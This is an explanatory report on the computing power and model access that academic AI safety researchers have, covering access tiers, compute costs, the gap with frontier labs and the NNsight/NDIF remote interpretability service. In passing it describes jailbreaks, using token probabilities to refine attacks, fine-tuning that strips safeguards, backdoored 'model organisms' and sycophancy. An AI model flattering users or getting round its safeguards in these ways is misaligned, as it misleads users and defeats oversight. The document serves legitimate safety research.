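# Shared computing and model access for academic AI safety research

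## What safety research needs from computers and models

AI safety research aims to find, understand or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Much of it now concerns large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). These models consist of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time as the model processes trillions of tokens of example text. Running the finished model uses the weights without changing them.

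Compute is the processing power needed to train, run or study a model. Nearly all of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so comparisons between facilities often use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute. The smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, gives about 400 trillion FLOPs per second for each H100 during training, or roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per H100-hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a much smaller model, estimates a price of €2 per GPU-hour, mostly on the older A100 chip.

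The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their leading models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on the company's servers and outsiders use the models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anybody may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but open source requires more than open weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the recipe for the training data.

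### Two separate shortages

Academic researchers can lack computing power or access to the model itself. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes these as distinct obstacles. *Context is Key* (2024) presents a benchmark for forecasting with the help of text, and the project faced both. The team wanted to apply one method to a range of language models. Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but a single test item needed more than 24 H100s working in parallel, which the team did not have. More computing power would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the method has to load a model's weights into memory and OpenAI does not publish them.

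A researcher with generous credit on a company's API can query a model far too large for any university machine, but cannot see any of the values computed inside it.

### The kinds of access

Much of the vocabulary for access comes from two papers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access by what a researcher can do: sample from a model, fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify them, or consult its training data and other background material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing.

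Black-box access lets researchers send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not inspect its internals. This is enough for standard test questions, hand-written attempts to get round safeguards (jailbreaks), and automated searches that try thousands of prompts and keep whatever works. It cannot show that a model lacks a fault, because any finite number of queries covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Researchers also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A company can widen this access without exposing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do so, including switching off the filters and supplying a version without the training that produces refusals.

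Before generating each token, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and some services share these sampling probabilities with users. Their main use is in measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give one specific harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that rate by sampling takes several hundred thousand queries, but a researcher who can see the probabilities can multiply together those of the answer's tokens to get the rate in one pass. This works only if the service reports probabilities for text the researcher chooses, and some services show only the few most likely tokens. Testers can also use probabilities to develop attacks, by keeping each change to a prompt that makes the harmful answer more likely. The probabilities don't show where in the model the answer arises. Companies have a reason to be cautious about sharing them because,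 as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data. It can test whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safeguards almost entirely. Researchers who fine-tune through a company's service typically upload examples and can then query the changed model, but they cannot see its weights. If the company does not disclose its training procedure either, results from two companies are hard to compare.

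Internal access means reading and changing the values that a model computes between input and output. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from those values whether the model represents some concept. The researcher can also make a deliberate change, called an intervention, such as setting part of the network to zero, and observe how the output changes. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter a user's views. An auditor who has only transcripts can only collect examples. If no classifier can tell from the internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might succeed. Internal access also includes gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change inside the model and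 which make automated attacks much more efficient. A host can offer all this on its own servers without letting anyone copy the weights, but the researcher then depends on the host's rules and on its willingness to keep that version of the model running.

Someone who holds the full weights needs no such permission and can repeat an experiment on the identical model years later, but needs the hardware to run it. Weights carry no readable record of how they were trained, so a researcher who finds a worrying behaviour cannot tell from the weights alone whether the training text contained examples of it or the model generalised from something else. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described this difficulty. Resolving it requires the training data and, ideally, checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training that show when a behaviour first appears. Even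 open releases seldom include the data, so this is the kind of access that researchers outside the developer most often lack.

### The early case for going beyond black-box queries

Bucknall and Trager wrote in October 2023, shortly after OpenAI and Google had released GPT-4 and PaLM 2 without their weights. They examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten studied openly available models, five used an API, and one used a model built in-house. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used the company's own models. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models act as their users and developers intend) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and research organisations and then added papers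 that cited them. This probably does not explain the contrast between academic and company papers.

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said the availability of models decided which projects they took up. The need for more access varied by type of research, though. People who tested models' behaviour still found plenty to do with plain queries, though one doctoral student complained about the cost of running enough of them for statistical significance. Interpretability researchers mostly worked on tiny models because their methods did not yet scale to large ones. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would offer sampling probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and background information, with deeper access for the researchers a company trusts most.

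Casper and colleagues made the stronger claim that audits which use only queries are not rigorous. Their main reasons, given above, are that queries cannot show that a fault is absent and that gradients, interventions and fine-tuning find faults that queries miss. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones. They also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open-weight model, with full access, and then transferred them. Internal access to one model can therefore help academics test another. To address the objection that deeper access invites leaks, they propose remote access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, secure rooms on company premises, and confidentiality duties like those that bind financial auditors.

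*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and stresses that it works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, and the question remains unsettled. RUSI, a British think tank, summarized a May 2026 meeting of about 40 specialists in *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which reports that there is still no shared operational definition of access.

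### Four kinds of safety work and their compute

How much compute a project needs depends mainly on two numbers, the size of the model and the quantity of text that passes through it. For training, *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the standard approximation

FLOPs ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens this gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a model of that size trained on a public Swiss supercomputer, puts the true figure at 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or about 6 million GPU-hours. Running a model costs about 2 × *N* per token, a third as much, because training also has to work backwards through the network to compute the adjustments. A factor of three cannot explain differences of many thousands between projects. The number of tokens can.

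Testing a model's behaviour only requires running it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) ran 1.56 billion tokens through Llama 3.1 70B. It is not a safety paper, but it shows the scale of a large test. The work took 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, about 30,000 times less than training Apertus, and ran on one server with eight GPUs. Researchers testing a closed model need no GPUs and pay by the token.

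Studying a model's internals also means running the model, with extra steps to record or alter the values inside. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measured the internal activity of twelve models of up to 9 billion parameters in about 380 GPU-hours on a shared Canadian academic cluster. At €2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about €760. This work requires access to the internals and enough memory to hold the model.

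In a third kind of work, researchers deliberately fine-tune a model to have a fault. They may train in a hidden trigger or a habit of deception, then check whether the usual safety methods detect or remove it. Many call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies used in biology. Researchers may also attack a model's safeguards directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 6.9-billion-parameter models on up to 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology text to see whether dangerous knowledge would return. By the formula above, one such attack takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, or under ten H100-hours at full speed. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to write many trial answers for each adjustment. The training runs in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), on models of 0.6 to 8 billion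 parameters, took between 9 and 38 hours on eight H100s, or roughly 70 to 310 GPU-hours each.

A careful study repeats its runs, so it needs more computing than a single run suggests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), training one billion-parameter model took 66 hours on an H200, the H100's successor, and the whole project took 11,396.6 GPU-hours.

Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than fine-tuning one, but some questions require it, especially questions about what a model learns from its training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing weapons-related biology from that text would leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. It did. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Training each model took about 15,600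 GPU-hours and 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many tokens as the longest fine-tuning attack.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used models of the same size to test whether text about AI shapes the behaviour of the AI trained on it. Each test question described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. When the team added synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving well, making up about 1 per cent of the training text, the figure fell to 9 per cent. Each run used about 20,000 H100-hours, or €40,000 at the price above, and the design required four variants. The team saved part of that cost by using a checkpoint published by O'Brien and colleagues as its baseline. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit,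 which would make later studies cheaper.

These are small models by industry standards. Meta reports using 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 1,500 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs used. No academic safety group trains at that scale. The next section covers the overall gap between universities and frontier labs.

### The memory sum

Safety research needs enough GPU memory as well as GPU-hours, because a model has to fit in the GPUs' memory to run at a reasonable speed. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. In 16-bit precision, the usual format for research, each parameter takes two bytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

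| Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 (a fifth full) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

Moving from a 70-billion-parameter model to a 405-billion-parameter one is harder than the table suggests. H100s usually come eight to a server, with 640 GB of memory in total. The larger model doesn't fit in that, so the researcher has to split it between two machines over a network and make the experiment work on the pieces. For this reason, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped academic lab at about 70 billion parameters. However, NVIDIA says the 405-billion model fits on a single server of eight newer H200 chips.

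Running a model takes memory for the text in progress as well as for the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA lists 16 GB as the minimum and recommends 33 GB. Studies that process many samples at once need still more, which is why *Context is Key* went from 11 H100s to more than 24. Fine-tuning also requires storing a gradient for every parameter it adjusts, and usually the running averages used to calculate the adjustments. Storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the weights to a half or a quarter of their size. This is often acceptable for testing behaviour, but it rounds the values that studies of internals measure.

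Current open-weight models have grown larger than those in the table. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In 16-bit precision, the weights take up 2,000 GB, which is the memory of 25 H100s. Only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), so each token takes less computation than with Llama 3.1 70B. The other 951 billion must still be kept in memory because the next token may need them.

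## How large the gap is and whether it holds academic research back

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, for a few days. The Brown University team surveyed researchers for three weeks in April 2024, recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and through Slack groups that link universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60 per cent of them PhD students. Respondents reported what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned.

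The sample of fifty volunteers is small and could be biased in either direction. People short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer, but the Slack groups probably reached well-connected departments more easily than poor ones.

### What academics have

Some respondents could keep four GPUs for weeks or get 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. The usual chips were the older A100, with 80 GB of memory, and two cheaper cards with 48 GB and 24 GB. In the team's training tests, four A100s did about the same work as two H100s, so the typical researcher had the equivalent of roughly two H100s.

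Few respondents could rent more GPUs, because 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that owning a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 or lower on a scale of 5. One reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said the queues grew much longer before conference deadlines. At 41 per cent of respondents' institutions, a job could not run across several servers. Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit precision does not fit on a single server with eight H100s or A100s, so those institutions could not run it on such servers, however many they had.

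The averages hide large differences. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four 24 GB cards in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national machine with 10,000 H100s to serve every university in the country. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users. In the United States, Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments that award PhDs rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million over the latest year of data, while it hardly moved at the 10th and 25th percentiles. About three-quarters of computing time on national machines also goes to the most research-intensive universities.

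Two later studies examined the hardware used for published papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, and found that projects typically used one to eight GPUs, with half or more using one to four. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined papers from three conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Among papers that gave enough detail, median computing capacity rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about what four A100s supply. Newer chips account for much of that rise. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count listed nine or more. Both studies include company authors. They also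 record only what finished projects used, which may be less than the researchers could have obtained or more than another student could get.

For most of what academics do with GPUs, four is enough to get started. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the respondents in the Brown survey used them to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57 per cent used them to analyse models. Training from scratch is much harder. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to reproduce the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with the fastest settings they could find:

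| Model size | Four 24 GB desktop cards | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days |

The last row matters for safety research because O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. both trained models of that size from scratch. Training each variant would have taken most of a year or longer on a typical academic allocation.

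These times assume that researchers know how to configure training efficiently. The team tried nearly 3,000 configurations, using methods such as splitting a model's stored values among several chips, moving some of them to the computer's ordinary memory, and recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. On average, the best configuration was 4.3 times faster than the default. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best.

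### What industry has

The best public estimates of industry's compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American labs at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
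| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from electrical power, spending and press reports, according to its methods page, *AI Chip Users* (2026). It produces the intervals by running many simulations with different plausible values. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because their parent companies also rent out computing power and use it for other products. H100-equivalents here compare chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so they leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for large models.

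Comparing two H100-equivalents with 1.7 million exaggerates the gap between individual researchers, because OpenAI's total serves around a billion users as well as its staff. Epoch AI estimates that research and training used about half of that total in 2025, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents. If 3,000 people shared that half (a number chosen only for illustration), each would have about 290 all year. Together, those 870,000 could supply the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' training runs in under a minute and a half.

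The gap is also widening. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the median hardware in Chen and colleagues' papers grew about 14-fold over five years. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers a company's whole fleet and the second covers the largest set-up that a paper describes, but this difference is unlikely to explain such different growth rates.

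Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most of the world's stock is outside the frontier labs. The five medians above add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million in January 2026. Universities have little of the remainder. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024.

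Individual data centers have grown to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects roughly four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The computing capacity of the largest site, measured in H100-equivalents, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000. Epoch AI starts this trend at the launch of Colossus 1.

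Industry therefore produces most of the leading models. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI traced none to academia. But of the papers on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Although safety researchers seldom need to build a leading model, they do need to study models that resemble the leading ones, and the evidence on whether they can is less encouraging.

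### Which models interpretability researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lags behind the models in use. For each of 184 papers from a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues, they recorded the largest open-weight model examined and its score on MMLU. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent examined only models that scored below 40 per cent.

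Part of the reason is that capable open models arrived late, and until then interpretability researchers outside companies had nothing better to study. Once models scoring 70 per cent or more became available, a small group of papers moved to them, but most of the field did not. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore suggest that engineering and infrastructure are also obstacles. Even a researcher with enough servers for one of the largest models must make the experiment's code work with the software that splits and compresses the model.

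That explanation fits the largest models better than the 60.6 per cent. Yi-34B, which the team names as a smaller but capable model, needs 68 GB for its weights in 16-bit precision, so it fits on one A100, and many academics had four. Researchers studying a model that scored below 40 per cent in 2024 often had other reasons. Small models let a student repeat an experiment hundreds of times, and earlier results on the same model provide a comparison. Interpretability methods also scaled badly, as researchers told Bucknall and Trager in interviews in 2023. Work on some papers had begun before the better models came out.

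The count covers only what Ferrando and colleagues chose to include in their review, so it leaves out anything published later. Where a model had no MMLU score, the team estimated one from the model's nearest neighbours. I think the 60.6 per cent figure is good evidence that a lag existed in 2024 but weak evidence about its cause.

### Whether more compute goes with more successful papers

Two large studies have looked for a link between the GPUs behind a paper and how well the paper does. Hao and colleagues used keywords to pick out 5,889 papers on foundation models from 34,828 accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, look for hardware details in each one. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

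The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total processing speed, which also reflects how new the chips are, correlated more strongly, and institutions with more of it tended to produce more-cited work. The team also compared accepted papers with 613 that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes such submissions. These had used less hardware on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

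The hardware data are thin, as only 16.5 per cent of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. The team checked the extraction on 312 papers whose authors had also answered the survey. GPT-4o mini had recovered a GPU count for 116 of them, while authors supplied one for 288. Among 140 papers with both figures, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out. Hao and colleagues write in their introduction that greater GPU access goes with higher acceptance rates at all eight venues, and in their conclusion that it makes publication at a top venue more likely. The evidence doesn't support these claims, because the data include rejected papers from only one conference, where accepted and rejected papers differed little.

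Chen and colleagues took a larger sample from a narrower field: 13,921 papers from the main programmes of the NLP conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. They checked their extraction against 400 papers that people had read and labelled, and it did well. They then calculated each paper's hardware as

capability = max over chip types of (number of GPUs × peak speed of each).

A paper that lists eight A100s, at about 310 trillion operations per second each, scores about 2,480 trillion. If it also mentions a single older chip, only the larger set-up counts. The measure requires both the chip model and the number of chips, which 5,360 papers gave. For the citation analysis, the team used only the 2,194 of these papers from 2020 to 2023, so that each had had some years to gather citations.

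Hardware turned out to be far more concentrated than success. In each of those years the fifth of papers with the most hardware had between 84 and 90 per cent of the total, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards. Of these well-equipped papers, 14.5 per cent reached the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. The team then compared papers after adjusting for topic, year, conference, the size of the author team and the number of organisations involved:

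| Measure of success | Change that goes with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among NLP papers on the same topic and from the same year | 3.52 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank by the field categories of OpenAlex, a database of publications | 1.26 points higher (could be zero) |
| Expected number of citations | 61 per cent higher |
| Chance of reaching the most-cited tenth | 3.84 percentage points higher |
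| Chance of an award | 0.86 points higher (could be zero) |

In the first row, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 5.77 points. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, so a move from four GPUs to forty is associated with a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Adding hardware to the model raised R², the share of the variation in rank that it explains, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. The 61 per cent is consistent with this small shift because a few papers with enormous citation counts can greatly raise an average but have little effect on ranks. Heavy computing may help to produce the occasional very famous paper while making little difference to ordinary ones.

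Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they know which GPUs a paper lists but not how long those GPUs ran, so a ten-minute test and a month of training count the same. Of 240 papers checked that listed GPUs, only 92 included any indication of how much computing they used. Papers that relied on a company's API usually list no hardware, although they may have used a great deal of the company's.

### Why the two results are compatible

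Hao and colleagues emphasise that papers using more compute tend to be cited more, and Chen and colleagues that compute explains very little of the variation between papers. Both can be right, because papers with more hardware can do better on average even if papers with the same hardware differ so much that knowing the hardware barely helps to predict how well any one paper does.

The studies also compared different things. Hao and colleagues plotted average citations against institutions' resources. Averaging smooths away most of the differences in luck and quality between individual papers, which makes a correlation look tighter. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not adjust this comparison for topic. Papers on language models and AI agents list much more hardware than papers on syntax, so if the fashionable topics also attract more citations, part of an unadjusted correlation reflects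 the choice of topic. For the number of GPUs alone, both teams found a similar link, positive but modest.

### Why neither shows what extra compute would do

Chen and colleagues caution that their estimate does not imply that academic groups' papers would rise by 3.52 percentile points if a funder gave every group ten times its present hardware.

Groups with more GPUs also differ in other ways that bring citations, such as collaborating with companies. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared the papers and published code of university, company and mixed teams in four areas of AI, and found that mixed teams had more success with both. Chen and colleagues found that papers with company authors list more hardware. A mixed team's citations may therefore come from the GPUs or from the company's engineers, data and reputation. Citations can also lead to more GPUs, since a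 group with several well-known papers finds it easier to win the grants that buy them.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this on 2,077 papers for which they had more information. Their estimate fell from 3.13 points to 2.74 when they controlled for the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the institution's visibility. Most of the association remained, which is evidence for some real effect, though talent and ambition are hard to measure.

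Other problems push the estimate down. Both studies consist almost entirely of accepted papers, so they miss projects that nobody attempted for lack of GPUs. Acceptance may also hide an effect among the papers they do include. A group with little hardware has to persuade reviewers with its idea or analysis, so its accepted papers are probably better than average in those respects.

Citations may not reflect the loss at all. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text. Researchers credited much of its performance to its training method until a controlled comparison showed that the method deserved less credit. The team attributes such delays partly to the cost of training, which leads many groups to skip controlled experiments. Neither dataset would show that researchers had followed a partly mistaken explanation for three years, except perhaps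 through citations to the original paper.

A provider of shared computing could produce better evidence than any of the above on whether the gap holds academic research back. If it received more good applications than it had GPUs for, it could award some of the places by lottery and compare what the winners and losers went on to produce.

### What limits safety researchers

Neither study measured the output of safety research. The closest category in Hao and colleagues' data is security, which includes resistance to attacks and overlaps with interpretability. Security papers had a lower median number of GPUs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues used topics only for adjustment and comparison, and did not separately estimate the link between hardware and citations for interpretability or safety. Their method also leaves out most work that tests a closed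 model through an API, because such papers have no GPUs to list. Citations are a doubtful measure here too, since a company might fix a dangerous fault because of a paper that few other researchers cite.

Asking researchers directly avoids some of these difficulties. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a report published in 2023. More of them named talent than compute as a factor in a project's success, a limit on which projects to take up, and a priority for extra money. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than company researchers but reported similar hardware use. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. The researchers who already used the most compute worried most about running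 short.

The survey covered AI researchers in general, and the field has changed a lot since. Its last finding probably still applies to safety research, where the groups that train models from scratch run short of compute first. CSET also warned that providing compute on a large scale could widen existing inequalities in who uses it.

There is much less evidence about safety researchers in particular. Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews can't establish how common any problem is, but they suggest that academics chose projects according to which models they could access. More GPUs would not remove this obstacle, which is not among CSET's main findings.

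## How NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric work

When a company publishes a model's weights, academics may study its internals, but they still need a machine with enough memory to hold it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service run from Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large open-weight models loaded on GPUs and lets many researchers run experiments on the internals of the same copy. They write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library.

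Researchers who experiment on a model's internals typically insert code between the steps of the network. With the usual tools, that code runs in the same program as the model, so each researcher loads their own copy. Some researchers attach hooks, small functions that run when the network reaches a chosen point. PyTorch, the library most of the field uses to build networks, supports hooks directly. Others use a library such as TransformerLens, which converts the model to a standard form with built-in access points.

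Reading and changing a model's internal values is easy when the model fits on one GPU. When a model spans sixteen GPUs, the software usually splits each layer between them, so a hook on one GPU can access only a slice of the values. The researcher's code has to collect the slices, change them and put them back in the right places. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild the same arrangement first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight so that the researcher describes the experiment and the National Deep Inference Fabric runs the model.

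### One experiment from start to finish

Their first example changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains thousands of neurons, which each produce one number for every token of the text. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the", sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10, and looks at the next word. With slightly different names from the original, the central lines are:

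```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line opens a tracing block and supplies the prompt. The second sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token, and the third keeps the model's output. Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF. Without it, the code runs on the researcher's own machine. The same experiment takes six lines with ordinary PyTorch hooks.

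The researcher first installs NNsight and registers with NDIF for a free key. The laptop never needs the model's weights, because NNsight downloads only the configuration and builds a skeleton that records the shape of every part.

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, no part of the model runs while Python reads the block. The names inside it refer to placeholders for values not yet computed. NNsight redefines Python's basic operations on these placeholders, so the second line records an operation without changing any numbers. The library can also do a trial run with fake values that have a size and a data type but no content. This catches many mistakes, such as combining two sets of values with mismatched sizes, before the request leaves the laptop.

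When the block ends, NNsight converts the record to JSON, a text format, and sends it to NDIF. The server queues the request for the model it names. The model processes the prompt until it reaches the chosen neurons in layer 16. The server sets three values there to 10, and every later layer computes from the changed values. If a model is too large for one GPU, every GPU receives the whole record. At each intervention the server gathers the slices of data from the GPUs, applies the change and splits the result again. The researcher's code is the same for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 405 billion.

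The server discards each intermediate value once no remaining step needs it and returns only what the researcher marked with `.save()`. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes `.save()` as the boundary between the placeholders inside the block and the real data outside it. The laptop downloads the saved output, and the last lines of the program pick the most probable next token, which is "lie" instead of the unaltered model's "truth".

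Many experiments need more than one run, so a researcher can group a series of runs in a session and send it to the server as a single request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for training a probe inside Llama 3.1 405B this way. They also show how to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters a model's behaviour, inside Llama 3.1 70B. The server creates the adapter, trains it on many batches of examples, and sends the finished weights to the laptop.

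### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the record an intervention graph. They start from the network itself, which they treat as a graph

*C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*).

The nodes in *V* are values, and the nodes in *A* are operations that turn values into other values. Each edge in *E* runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The edges never form a directed loop, so the network can always finish its calculation.

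An intervention adds a second, much smaller graph, *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), which holds the researcher's own calculations. Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

- getters, *G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′, which carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations;
- setters, *S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A*, which carry a value from the researcher's graph to one of the model's operations.

The intervention graph is the union of all the small graphs the researcher defines. NNsight joins it to the model's graph just before the run, a step the team calls interleaving.

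Activation patching, a standard interpretability technique, uses both kinds of edge. The researcher copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. In one of the paper's examples, the first prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in and the second asks the same about the Louvre. A getter reads the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum", and a setter writes it over the corresponding value for "Louvre" before the next layer runs. The model then outputs Rome as the Louvre's city, which is evidence that this value encodes the landmark's identity.

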